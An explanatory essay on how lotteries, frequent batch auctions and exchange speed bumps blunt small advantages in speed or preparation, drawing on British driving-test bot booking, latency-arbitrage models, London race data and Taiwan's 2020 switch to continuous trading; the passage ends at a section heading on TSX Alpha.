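# Lotteries, Batch Auctions and Speed Bumps as Defenses Against Faster or Smarter Agents

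## Kinds of advantage and three uses of chance

Lotteries, batch auctions and speed bumps are rules that lower the reward for being slightly faster, cleverer or better prepared than other people. A lottery gives out a scarce thing by random draw among those eligible. In a frequent batch auction, a financial exchange collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price. A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange applies to some or all incoming orders. Random inspection and sortition, the filling of public roles by random draw, belong to the same family. Athens began to choose jurors by lot in the fifth century BC, as Jon Elster recounts in his lectures *Taming Chance* (1987). Speed bumps became useful only once computers had taken over trading.

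Lotteries, batch auctions and speed bumps all respond to a capability asymmetry, a lasting difference between participants in speed, information, prediction, persuasion or the number of attempts they can make. Advantage-seeking means using such a difference to get a larger share of money, places or influence than others get under the same rules. It need not involve cheating.

### The race for driving tests

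In Great Britain, learner drivers book the practical test through the website of the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, the agency opens a new week of appointments each Monday at 6am, 24 weeks ahead, and cancelled slots reappear at any hour. Appointments are first come, first served.

A program can notice a free slot and fill in the form almost instantly, much faster than a person. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) reports that by 2025 automated programs, or bots, were booking tests as soon as they became available. DVSA allowed one booking at a time per provisional licence number but did not check that the number belonged to the person booking, so resellers could hold many slots under many numbers. A buyer booked any test, however distant, and the reseller swapped it for a better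 one. Some learners had more than 100 swaps made in their name. The official fee was £62, but some buyers paid up to £500. Of the 21,656 people who answered the question in a DVSA call for evidence, 31% said they had used a reseller. The share among all learners is probably lower, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call.

Technical barriers did not stop bots for long. Daily requests to the booking site rose from about 10 million to about 50 million in the year to September 2025, and bot developers beat one important new barrier within a day.

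DVSA then acted against accounts but did not change the race for appointments. Since 12 May 2026 only learners may book or change a car test, and in its first round of enforcement the agency suspended online booking for 1,178 licence numbers, according to DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*. It also added identity checks on swaps. Between the end of March and the end of July, the share of appointments still open to book rose from 7.7% to 11.8%, while the median wait between booking and test grew from 9.0 to 11.1 weeks, according to DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026). The agency had expected the longer wait because it had closed the unofficial routes to earlier tests. It had also hired more examiners, so the new rules account for only part of the rise in availability.

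DVSA lost an estimated 1.1 million driving tests to the pandemic and could not recruit enough examiners afterwards. Bots did not cause the resulting shortage, but they changed who got the slots and at what price. A lottery would not have added any tests either.

Appointments are resold outside Britain too. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) describes how resellers took visa interviews at German consulates in the Middle East and sold them for as much as $500. The German Foreign Office consulted economists, who proposed a lottery and tested it in the laboratory.

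### Five kinds of advantage

In the driving-test case, the bot's most obvious advantage is speed. The bot and the learner both know that slots open at 6am on Monday and want the same one, but the bot's request arrives first.

An information advantage is knowing something relevant that others do not. Many learners believed that DVSA released every appointment on Monday morning, so they queued for early dates that were never going to appear then, while services that scan for cancellations could see a slot whenever it came free. Speed and information often come together, since a fast participant usually learns things sooner, but a defense against speed may do nothing about information. A stock dealer who posts prices loses money whenever the person who accepts them knows more, a loss economists call adverse selection. The dealer covers it by widening the gap between buying and selling prices,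 as Aldridge explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of trading rules. A delay of a few hundred microseconds can cancel a lead of a few microseconds, but it does not remove the advantage of a trader who already knows next week's earnings report.

Prediction is the ability to forecast what other people, or the institution itself, will do next. In Elster's example, examiners tend to deliberately vary which parts of a subject they test each year, which creates a pattern that a student could in theory study instead of the subject. The student could do this without a leaked exam, and even before the examiner has written it.

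Persuasion means influencing whoever makes the decision, through argument and charm or through bribes and threats. It matters a great deal wherever a judge, committee or official has discretion. It gives almost no advantage in the driving-test system, because DVSA's telephone staff cannot create appointments and see only the slots the public sees.

Making more attempts is a different kind of advantage, because it requires no skill at any single attempt. A reseller with a hundred licence numbers can hold a hundred slots. A plain lottery handles this advantage worse than any other. Suppose 1,000 people enter a draw for ten places, and one more person enters 100 times under different names. Each honest entrant has a chance of about 0.9%, while the person with 100 entries can expect to win about 0.9 of a place, so the draw again favours people with the resources to enter many times.

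### Payment by rank

First come, first served allocates slots by order of arrival, regardless of the size of the gap between requests. A request that arrives a millionth of a second ahead wins the same slot as one that arrives an hour ahead.

Suppose two firms want a prize worth £100 that goes to whichever asks first, and faster equipment costs £30. If neither buys the equipment, each wins half the time and expects £50. If only one buys it, that firm always wins and makes £70 after paying for the equipment, while its rival gets nothing. If both buy it, each again wins half the time and expects £20. Buying is therefore better whether the rival holds back (£70 instead of £50) or buys (£20 instead of nothing), so both firms buy and each expects £30 less than if neither had. When a still faster machine appears at the same price, they face the same choice and both buy again, bringing their combined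 spending to £120 for a £100 prize.

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and Aldridge describes the race among high-speed trading firms the same way. The Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* adds that some firms buy speed to exploit out-of-date prices and others to protect their own prices, and that investors ultimately bear the cost.

Let *d* be one firm's lead over the other. When the reward depends on rank, the firm's chance of winning is 0 if *d* is negative, one half if *d* is zero, and 1 if *d* is positive, however small the lead. That jump makes a tiny lead worth £30. If the institution instead collects requests over a day and then draws lots, the chance is one half for any *d*, provided that both requests arrive in time, so a faster machine gives no advantage. A jump remains at the closing time. It hardly matters for driving tests, since anyone can apply early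 in the day, but it matters more in markets, where news may break just before the close and only the fastest can still act on it.

People also waste effort on things other than speed. Elster mentions men who injured themselves to escape military service, and applicants to medical school who might spend years collecting experience for admission points. He also says that the last-placed team in American professional basketball used to get the first choice of new players, which gave weak teams a reason to lose, until the league replaced that rule with a draw among the lowest-placed teams.

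A contest is wasteful when only the winner gains from the lead, but many contests have wider benefits. Students who work hard to win a university place learn something on the way, and a rule that made the work pointless would do harm. Elster acknowledges that people will not spend years qualifying for positions that are handed out at random. He also suspects that awarding research grants at random would do more harm than the unreliability of peer review might suggest, because the pool of applicants would change once people knew how the money was awarded.

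### What chance can do

Chance can remove the reward for a small lead. When a draw decides among all who applied in time, or among all who passed a threshold, nobody in that group gains by being slightly ahead. This use of chance counters advantages in speed, as well as small advantages in preparation or polish.

Chance can also hide an institution's future actions from people who would otherwise prepare for them, as when a tax office picks some of its spot checks at random. Elster gives the example of the Naskapi, a hunting people of Labrador, who heated the shoulder blade of a caribou and read the direction of the hunt from the cracks. One anthropologist conjectured that the practice kept the animals from learning where the hunters would go, though Elster is not sure that the effect was real. In game theory, the precise version of this idea is the mixed strategy, in which a player chooses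 among actions with set probabilities and so secures a known average payoff however clever the opponent is. Institutions may still dislike choosing at random. A military commander who lost a battle after choosing the plan with dice would struggle to justify that to an inquiry, even if the dice were the right method.

Finally, chance can keep people from influencing who decides. If the prosecution could choose the jury, it would choose friendly jurors. If an impartial rule named the jurors long in advance, the defendant would have time to bribe them. Drawing jurors at the last moment prevents both, so Elster argues that a lottery can be better than either a discretionary choice or a fixed schedule. Officials who have no say in the outcome also have no favors to sell, and no one gains by threatening them. Elster writes mainly about bribes and threats, but the reasoning extends to lawful persuasion,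 because a skilled advocate also gains from knowing months ahead whom to persuade. After the draw, however, the advocate can still try to persuade whoever was chosen.

None of these uses of chance protects against someone who can enter many times, and none helps much against a participant with a large, lasting information advantage.

Neither batch auctions nor fixed delays are random in themselves. A batch auction treats all orders that arrive within its interval as simultaneous. This creates ties, which the exchange often breaks by lot, though it can also give each tied order a proportional share. If every incoming order waits for a fixed delay, such as the 350 microseconds on the American exchange IEX, the orders still arrive in the same sequence, but a posted price can be updated to reflect news before a fast order reaches it. A lead shorter than the delay therefore gives no advantage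 against that price. In both cases the exchange does not treat people differently because of a tiny difference in time, and a lottery does the same for tiny differences of other kinds.

### Defense, fairness and experiments

People also draw lots for reasons unrelated to anyone seeking an advantage. Most people feel that a fair lottery is the right way to settle equally strong claims to an indivisible thing, and Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, asks what a theory of justice must contain to support that intuition. Because the thing can't be shared equally, the lottery gives each person an equal chance of getting it.

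One way to tell fairness from defense is to imagine that nobody could change their behavior in response to the rule. Two patients with the same need for one kidney would still deserve a fair draw, but a lottery meant to stop people from buying faster software would have no purpose. Fairness calls for a draw only when claims are equal or cannot be ranked, while defense can justify one even when one candidate is plainly better. Elster imagines that citizen X is more qualified for office than citizen Y, and points out that X would have time to plan how to exploit the office if X knew in advance that they would get it. A city might then reasonably prefer a draw between them.

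In practice the motives mix. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends lotteries between equal claims partly because, unlike auctions, they exclude unjust influences, which makes this argument from fairness nearly an argument from defense. Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, goes further and traces every argument for drawing lots to one "sanitizing effect", which is that a lottery decides without using any reasons. This excludes bad reasons, such as a bribe or a microsecond's head start, but it also excludes good ones, so a defensive lottery always has a drawback when the candidates really differ.

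Experiments use chance for another purpose, to keep researchers' own hopes from distorting the result. A doctor who chose which patients got a new drug might unconsciously pick the healthier ones, making the drug look better than it is. Random assignment prevents this. The researcher faces no opponent, although Elster remarks that the situation is almost a game between two people, with the conscious mind guarding against the unconscious one.

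Every lottery, batch auction, delay and random inspection can be judged by which advantages it cancels, which it leaves, and what drawbacks it has. The same criteria apply to defenses that don't use chance, such as the driving-test reforms. DVSA's identity checks cancelled much of the advantage of holding many licence numbers. They left the Monday race in place, so a learner with a quick connection still beats one without. They also stopped driving instructors from seeing which tests were free.

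## Frequent batch auctions

Nearly all large stock exchanges use continuous trading, which means they process each order as soon as it arrives. This first-come, first-served rule makes traders race over millionths of a second, much as people race for driving tests. A frequent batch auction removes most of that race.

### A race to trade at old prices

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell a share. Suppose a trading firm offers to buy at $10.00 and to sell at $10.02, while the share is worth $10.01. An investor who wants to buy immediately pays one cent more than the share is worth, and one who wants to sell immediately gets one cent less. The two-cent gap, called the spread, is the firm's income for standing ready to trade.

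Then news arrives that makes the share worth $10.11. The firm's offer to sell at $10.02 is now out of date, so the firm sends a message to cancel it. Other firms see the same news at the same moment and send orders to buy at $10.02, which would earn them nine cents a share. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whichever arrives first wins. Profit from trading against an out-of-date offer like this is called latency arbitrage, and traders call the attempt to get it sniping.

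Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the race to this one-at-a-time processing. Suppose that *N* firms are equally fast. One of them posted a price and wants to cancel it, while the other *N* − 1 want to trade against it. Each firm's message is equally likely to be processed first, so the firm that posted the price fails to cancel in time with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. That probability is 50% with two firms, 80% with five and 90% with ten, even though no firm has private information or a faster machine.

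The firm recovers its losses by charging investors a wider spread, and Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, gives the condition that fixes its width. Any firm can choose to post prices or to snipe, so in the long run the two must pay equally well. Say that nine investors trade one share each for every piece of news, that each piece of news moves the value by ten cents, and that investors pay *h* cents more than the true value (or receive *h* cents less). Between one piece of news and the next, the firm posting prices earns 9*h* from investors. It then loses 10 − *h* with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, while each sniper gains 10 − *h* with probability 1/*N*. The two roles pay the same when

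9*h* − (10 − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N* = (10 − *h*)/*N*

which simplifies to 9*h* = 10 − *h*, so *h* is one cent and the spread is two cents. The number of firms drops out. Without sniping, competition between firms in this model would push the spread to zero, so the whole two cents is the price of the race.

With five firms, each firm makes 1.8 cents per piece of news in either role. If the equipment needed to compete costs less than that, more firms join until the profit is gone. The nine cents that investors pay is then all spent on cables, computers and engineers.

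Sniping also makes it expensive to trade in large amounts. A firm that offers 10,000 shares at an old price can lose money on all of them, but only a few investors want that many, so firms offer fewer.

In a 2013 draft of the same paper, Budish and colleagues looked for these races between a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The two prices move almost perfectly together over a day, an hour or a minute. Over a single millisecond, however, their median correlation in 2011 was 0.0073, almost zero, because each product has its own order book and one price always changes first. They counted about a thousand chances a day to profit from the gap, worth about $75 million a year.

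As trading firms got faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical arbitrage opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each unit traded hardly changed. Spread Networks spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5.

### How the auction works

A frequent batch auction divides the trading day into short intervals. The 2013 draft proposed one second, and the published paper gives a tenth of a second as its example. During an interval, traders can send, change or cancel orders, and nobody else sees these orders. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price, finds the price at which supply meets demand, and carries out every trade at that price. It then publishes the result. Orders that did not trade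 carry over to the next interval unless their owners withdraw them.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives a small example. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 and 50 at 9.99. Sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and 50 at 10.01. Twenty shares trade at 10.00, leaving 30 for sale at that price.

The exchange must then decide which sellers get to trade. At the same price, orders left over from earlier intervals can go first, but orders from the same interval count as tied. If two sellers each offered 25 shares and only 20 could be sold, a random draw would let one of them sell all 20, while a proportional rule would let each sell ten. The trading firm Citadel Securities points out in *Market Lens* (2022) that under a proportional rule, people may send larger orders than they want in order to get a larger share. This is similar to entering a lottery many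 times.

A speed advantage that is short relative to the interval between auctions rarely matters. Suppose the interval is 100 milliseconds, or 100,000 microseconds, and a fast trader needs 200 microseconds to react to news while a slow one needs 300. If news arrives in the first 99,700 microseconds, both react in time. If it arrives in the last 200, neither does, and both wait for the next auction. The fast trader's lead matters only if the news arrives in the 100 microseconds between, which is 0.1% of the interval. In general, a lead of δ matters in a fraction δ/τ of an interval of length τ, whereas in continuous trading it matters for every piece of news. If the news is the result of the previous auction, the lead gives no advantage, because everyone gets that result when the new interval begins.

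The longer a trader's lead, the more often it gives an advantage. With a 100-millisecond batch interval, a trader who was ten milliseconds ahead would have an advantage 10% of the time, so the interval has to be long compared with the leads it is meant to cancel.

Even inside the critical 0.1%, fast traders have to compete on price. Suppose the slow firm's offer at $10.02 is still in the auction after news has raised the value to $10.11, and two fast firms know it. In continuous trading, the first to arrive would buy at $10.02. In the auction, a bid of $10.05 loses to one of $10.06, so the two firms have reason to bid each other up almost to $10.11, and the slow firm sells at close to the new value. This protection needs at least two fast firms, because a lone fast trader would still buy at $10.02.

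All of this assumes that the exchange runs the auction honestly. On some blockchains, one party chooses the order of transactions within each batch and can profit from that choice.

### Traders who know more

A batch auction does very little to protect firms from traders with better information. Suppose a trader learns that somebody will offer $12 a share for the company tomorrow and places an order to buy at up to $11. The firm offering shares at $10.02 hasn't heard the news, so it has no reason to cancel its offer in the extra tenth of a second the auction gives it. The auction clears at about $10.02, and the trader makes nearly $2 a share.

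Informed traders can even make a batch auction more expensive than continuous trading. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, add informed traders to the model of Budish and colleagues and find that sellers can then charge a markup that competition does not remove. In their example, one or two buy orders arrive, with equal probability. Each order suggests that a buyer has good news, so the share is worth 1 if one order arrives and 2 if two do. A seller with two shares could break even by asking 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

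The seller does better by asking 1.5 for the first share. If one order arrives, the seller gets 1.5 for something worth 1. If two arrive, both shares sell at 2, which is what they are worth. The markup survives because a rival who undercuts it loses money on average. Suppose a rival offers one share at 1.4. When one order arrives, the rival gains 0.4. When two arrive, the second-cheapest offer sets the price for everybody, so the rival gets 1.5 for a share worth 2 and loses 0.5.

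Eibelshäuser and Smetak conclude that continuous trading is cheaper than batch auctions when trading is busy and informed traders are common relative to public news, and more expensive in the opposite case. They also propose letting traders make their orders depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction, which removes the markup completely in their model.

### Measuring the race in London

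For a long time, nobody could measure the cost of latency arbitrage because ordinary exchange data record only the orders that changed the book, which leaves out the losers of each race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used a legal request to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), the data contained 2.2 billion messages and about 71,000 races a day.

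Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, about one a minute, for a company in the FTSE 100. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Races made up about 22% of the volume traded in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They did most of the sniping, taking about 80% of the shares traded in races, but had posted only 42% of those shares. Much of the money therefore went to them from smaller or slower firms that had posted prices.

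The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races when profit was measured one second later. Race profits totaled 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading. At that rate, race profits in stock markets worldwide would be about $5 billion a year. As a share of trading outside races, they were 0.53 basis points, or about £5 on a £100,000 purchase. The average spread that traders paid was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper.

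The race counts are reliable because they come from a complete record. The $5 billion and 17% estimates need more assumptions. The $5 billion figure comes from extending nine weeks of London data to the rest of the world. The 17% figure depends on firms passing on all of the savings and on their other costs staying the same, but other costs did change when Taiwan changed its trading rules.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

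Until 2020, much of the evidence for batch auctions came from theory, computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite a series of experiments by Aldrich and López Vargas in which batch auctions gave lower trading costs than continuous trading. These results support the basic logic of batch auctions, but a laboratory market is simpler than an exchange where thousands of people trade for many different reasons.

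The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that used batch auctions all day. Between 2010 and 2014 it cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better overall at the shorter interval. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched from five-second auctions to continuous trading. The main index fell 3.7% that day amid heavy selling across Asia, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. The pandemic was disrupting stock markets worldwide, which makes the effect of the switch hard to isolate.

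Indriawan and colleagues paired each of the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with a South Korean company of similar size, trading volume and volatility. South Korea had a similar early experience of the pandemic but did not change its trading rules, so if costs rose more in Taiwan, the switch is the likely reason. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the worst months, and got similar results when they included them.

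Adverse selection, measured as the price move against the quoting firm in the 15 seconds after a trade, rose by 36% relative to South Korea. The rest of the spread, which covers the firm's other costs and profit, fell by 11%. This may be because firms that could adjust their positions at any moment found it cheaper to hold shares, but the cause can't be determined from the data. The overall cost of trading rose by 5.1%, volume by 5.8% and volatility by 5.4%. Prices did not clearly become more accurate.

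The increase in trading costs was concentrated in the most heavily traded stocks. Indriawan and colleagues split their sample into three groups by volume, and in the least traded third the two changes cancelled out, leaving trading costs unchanged. The race model would predict this, since heavily traded stocks have more links to other markets and therefore more news to race for.

Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) also studied smaller companies. As Aldridge summarizes their study, trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies after the switch, while the accuracy of large companies' prices barely changed. Fast traders benefited more than slow ones, and private investors who traded smaller companies lost more than before. So a change can improve a market on average and still widen the gap between fast and slow traders. An earlier draft by Riccò and Wang, which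 Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite, found lower spreads under the auctions, as Indriawan and colleagues did.

Citadel Securities, which earns money by posting prices in continuous markets, reports benefits on almost every measure. It compared the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as the control. The number of shares on offer at the five best prices more than doubled, and for the 30 most traded stocks it rose four- to fivefold. The firm also reports 15% more trading, 18% less volatility and savings for investors of NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year.

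Citadel Securities subtracts Hong Kong's 80% rise in the value of trading from Taiwan's 95% rise. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 instead gives a smaller gain of about 8%, close to the 5.8% that Indriawan and colleagues found. Hong Kong's short-term volatility was only about a fifth of Taiwan's before Taiwan switched to continuous trading, so it is a doubtful guide to what Taiwan's would have been without the switch. Even Citadel Securities' higher estimate of the savings corresponds to a spread only 0.2 basis points narrower, while the 5.1% rise in the spread that Indriawan and colleagues measured is about 1.1 basis points. Citadel Securities could not observe a spread during the auction years, so its lower estimate uses volatility as a substitute. Taiwan also introduced new order types on the day of the switch, so all three studies count any benefit from those as a benefit of continuous trading.

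Much of the remaining disagreement may arise because the studies looked at different stocks. Continuous trading made trades more expensive in the busiest stocks, where traders have a lot of news to race to act on. It made no difference to cost in quieter large companies, and it helped in smaller companies, where orders are rare and a missed auction matters more. This pattern fits the results of both Indriawan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, but not those of Citadel Securities, which found the largest gains in the most traded stocks. The conflict is partly due to different measures. Citadel Securities counts shares on offer at several prices, some of them well away from the best one, while Indriawan and colleagues measure what traders paid. A large buyer could benefit from the extra shares even as the typical trade became more expensive. But the two also disagree about costs near the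 best price, and there Indriawan and colleagues deserve more weight because their study has a closer control group and no commercial interest.

Taiwan is also an imperfect test of the original proposal, because its auctions lasted five seconds, fifty times the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggested. Five seconds is long enough for a trader to want to cancel an order or react to another market, so the wait was a far greater burden than a tenth of a second would be, and it gave hardly any more protection against sniping.

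### No price between auctions

Continuous trading produces a public price with every trade, but a batch auction produces no new price until the interval ends, so news that arrives just after one auction cannot affect the price until the next. Aldridge treats this delay as the main drawback of batching and cites Du and Zhu's (2017) model of how often a market should trade. In the model, trading should happen as often as news arrives if the news is scheduled, but far more often if it comes at random, as most market-moving news does, because traders who cannot react promptly are left with more or fewer shares than they want.

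Estimates of the best interval are nonetheless short enough to be practical. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that Du and Zhu estimated a couple of auctions a second and that Fricke and Gerig (2018) estimated about half a second between auctions. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2022) rematched a sequence of orders from a continuous market in auctions one second apart, and the trades and prices were nearly the same. Auctions a minute apart made price crashes much less severe. The exercise holds the orders fixed, but people would presumably send different orders under different rules.

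*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) presents the strongest theoretical case against batching. In its model, traders differ in how much they dislike waiting. On a continuous exchange, a trader in a hurry can pay the spread and trade immediately. In a batch auction, everyone waits, on average for half the interval. Orders may also go unfilled when there are too many on one side, and this risk keeps some traders away. Under the model's assumptions, which include a moderate flow of traders and limited adverse selection, batch auctions produce less total benefit than continuous trading.

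The waiting loss in that model is proportional to the length of the interval. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, which an ordinary investor would never notice. A firm that has just bought shares and wants to offset the risk in another market might notice, and the delay would make it charge slightly more. Unlike the waiting loss, the uncertainty about whether an order will go through does not disappear as the interval shortens, although the next chance to trade comes sooner.

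### Periodic auctions in Europe

European traders already use a weaker form of batch auction. Several venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and investors choose where to send each order. The use of periodic auctions grew after the European Union capped trading in dark pools, venues that hide orders until they trade. In January 2019, periodic auctions still accounted for only about 1.5% of European trading volume, according to Eibelshäuser and Smetak.

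In 2019 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed these auctions and found that most of them did not set their own prices. Aldridge reports that 99.9% of orders in them copied a reference price from elsewhere, and about 80% of the trades took place at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous exchange. ESMA proposed to stop counting auctions that trade only at the midpoint as price-forming. Because these auctions depended on continuous trading for their prices, they are not evidence of what would happen if a whole market gave it up.

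Periodic auctions may still protect slower traders. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite a study of British shares by Ibikunle and Zhang (2021) in which trading moved toward periodic auctions when latency arbitrage increased. The authors read this as slower traders seeking protection. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the auctions protected them.

Periodic auctions have since grown a great deal. The trading firm Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) put them at 13% of European volume in April 2026, against 52% for continuous trading with visible orders. Virtu and ESMA may not count total volume the same way, so the real growth is probably somewhat less than a rise from 1.5% to 13%.

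On 30 April 2026 ESMA opened a call for evidence on how European share trading has changed. In *ESMA call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman reports that visible continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025, and that closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and direct trades with investment firms made up the difference. Linklaters reports in *ESMA launches call for evidence on the structure of European equity markets* that trading on order books of some kind held steady at around 75 to 80% of volume. ESMA asked for responses by 30 June and planned a feedback statement for the second half of 2026. If more trading moves to venues that copy their prices from the continuous exchanges, fewer orders remain on those exchanges to set the prices.

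### Why exchanges keep the race

Budish, Lee and Shim modeled competition between American exchanges to find out why the exchanges have not introduced batch auctions, which might be expected to win customers by making trading cheaper for investors. Budish summarizes the results in his 2023 talk.

American exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade. They make more from selling speed, such as faster data feeds and space for trading firms' computers next to their own. These sales bring in more than $1 billion a year. Firms buy these products because being first is profitable, so an exchange that ended the race to be first would destroy its own market for them.

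In the model, an exchange that switched alone would still gain. Any American exchange can trade any listed share, and investors can easily send their orders wherever prices are best, so narrower spreads would draw them in even if the exchange started small. It could then charge a fee for the better service. But its rivals could copy the design. Once several exchanges ran batch auctions, competition would push the fee back to zero, and the exchanges would also have lost their revenue from selling speed, leaving them all poorer than before. One stable outcome is therefore that no exchange switches, because each expects the others to follow if it does. Budish compares this to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that here the investors pay for the cooperation.

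Volume gives exchanges another reason not to adopt batch auctions, because they benefit from more trading whether it comes from investors or from firms racing one another. About a fifth of FTSE 100 trading in London took place in races, and an exchange that charges by the trade earns a fee on each of those trades. In Taiwan, volume rose after the switch to continuous trading even though trading in the busiest stocks became more expensive. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, in *Future work plans of the TWSE* (2021), counted the change as a success and reported that the number of orders had risen by nearly 50%.

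Most investors would not notice a cost of half a basis point, so they have little reason to oppose latency arbitrage, but a handful of trading firms share billions of dollars a year from it and have strong reason to defend it. In the United States, Cboe won regulatory approval in 2021 to run periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges and planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

Budish argues that a regulator could break the deadlock without forcing every exchange to change. Requiring batch auctions would certainly work, but in the model it might be enough to make switching first profitable, for instance by protecting the first exchange from imitators for a while. The case for a trial is stronger than the case for a mandate, because Taiwan's smaller companies did better without auctions and nobody has run a whole market on tenth-of-a-second ones. Meanwhile, several exchanges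 have proposed keeping continuous trading and briefly delaying some incoming orders, which would disrupt their business less.

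## Speed bumps and random closing times

A speed bump leaves continuous trading in place but adds a delay, usually between a third of a millisecond and a few milliseconds. A firm that has paid for a ten-microsecond lead might lose it, depending on who has to wait and whether everyone waits equally long.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) lists the delays in use at the time. Where the table gives a range, the exchange draws each delay at random.

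| Venue | Start | Who waits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX (United States) | October 2013 | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| Aequitas NEO (Canada) | March 2015 | Traders taking a posted price | 3 to 9 milliseconds |
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | September 2015 | Traders taking a posted price | 1 to 3 milliseconds |
| Thomson Reuters (United States) | June 2016 | Everyone, except when cancelling | 0 to 3 milliseconds |
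| NYSE American (United States) | July 2017 | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex (Germany) | June 2019 | Traders taking a posted price | 1 or 3 milliseconds, fixed |

### One race under four rules

Suppose a firm is offering shares at $10.02 when news makes them worth more. A sniper's order to buy reaches the exchange 200 microseconds after the news, and the firm's message to cancel arrives at 210 microseconds. If the exchange adds no delay, the sniper wins by 10 microseconds, a typical margin in the London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured.

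An equal delay for everyone does not by itself change who wins the race. If all messages wait 350 microseconds, the sniper's order reaches the book at 550 microseconds and the cancellation at 560, so the sniper still wins.

IEX avoids this problem by changing some prices itself. In *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the American appeals judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains that every incoming message, including a cancellation, takes 350 microseconds to cross a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable. Meanwhile, IEX's own software watches prices on other exchanges and, when it detects that a price is about to move, cancels or reprices the orders that have become out of date. News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the New Jersey data centers that house the exchanges' computers, so IEX can usually act before even an order sent at the instant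 of the news has crossed the coil.

IEX's coil protects only the orders that IEX's software manages. For this reason, *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) counts IEX's delay as unequal, although it is often described as the same for everybody. The software can also wrongly predict a price change and move an offer away from a buyer who had no speed advantage.

Delaying only the traders who take a posted price gives the firm that posted it time to cancel. With a one-millisecond delay, the sniper's order reaches the book at 1,200 microseconds and the cancellation at 210. A firm five times slower would still cancel in time, at 1,050 microseconds. This design therefore helps slower firms post prices, while an equal delay for all traders does not.

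The firm can use the same millisecond to back out of trades with people who are not sniping. Chen and colleagues compare speed bumps to "last look" in currency markets, a controversial practice that lets a broker reject a trade shortly after a customer has accepted the price.

Some exchanges sell the right to skip the delay. On TSX Alpha, a firm posting prices could avoid the wait by paying a higher fee and offering at least a minimum number of shares, 500 or 700 for most stocks. In the race above, a firm that paid would cancel at 210 microseconds and win, while one that did not would face a random delay like the sniper's. In a 2016 draft, Chen and colleagues argue that paying to skip the delay has the same result as buying faster equipment, except that the money goes to the exchange. The head start does not help a firm that cannot react before it ends.

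A random delay for everyone makes a small lead almost worthless. Suppose the exchange holds each message for a random time between 1 and 3 milliseconds. If one message arrives δ ahead of another, and the possible delays span a range *L*, the earlier message reaches the book first with probability

1/2 + δ/*L* − δ²/(2*L*²)

With a lead of 10 microseconds and a range of 2,000, the probability is 50.5%. Without the delay it would be 100%.

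The sniper can win back the advantage by sending more copies of its order. Each copy draws its own delay, and only the earliest copy matters. Chen and colleagues, following Budish and colleagues, therefore call each copy a lottery ticket for a short delay. Against a single cancellation, *n* copies win about *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 90% with nine copies. The other firm can restore even odds by sending nine copies of its cancellation, but then both firms have a reason to send a tenth. Messages are cheaper than microwave towers, so this contest may waste less money than a race for speed, but the exchange has to process the extra traffic. The exchange could give every message from one firm the same delay, though a firm with several accounts would still get several draws.

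### TSX Alpha's random delay

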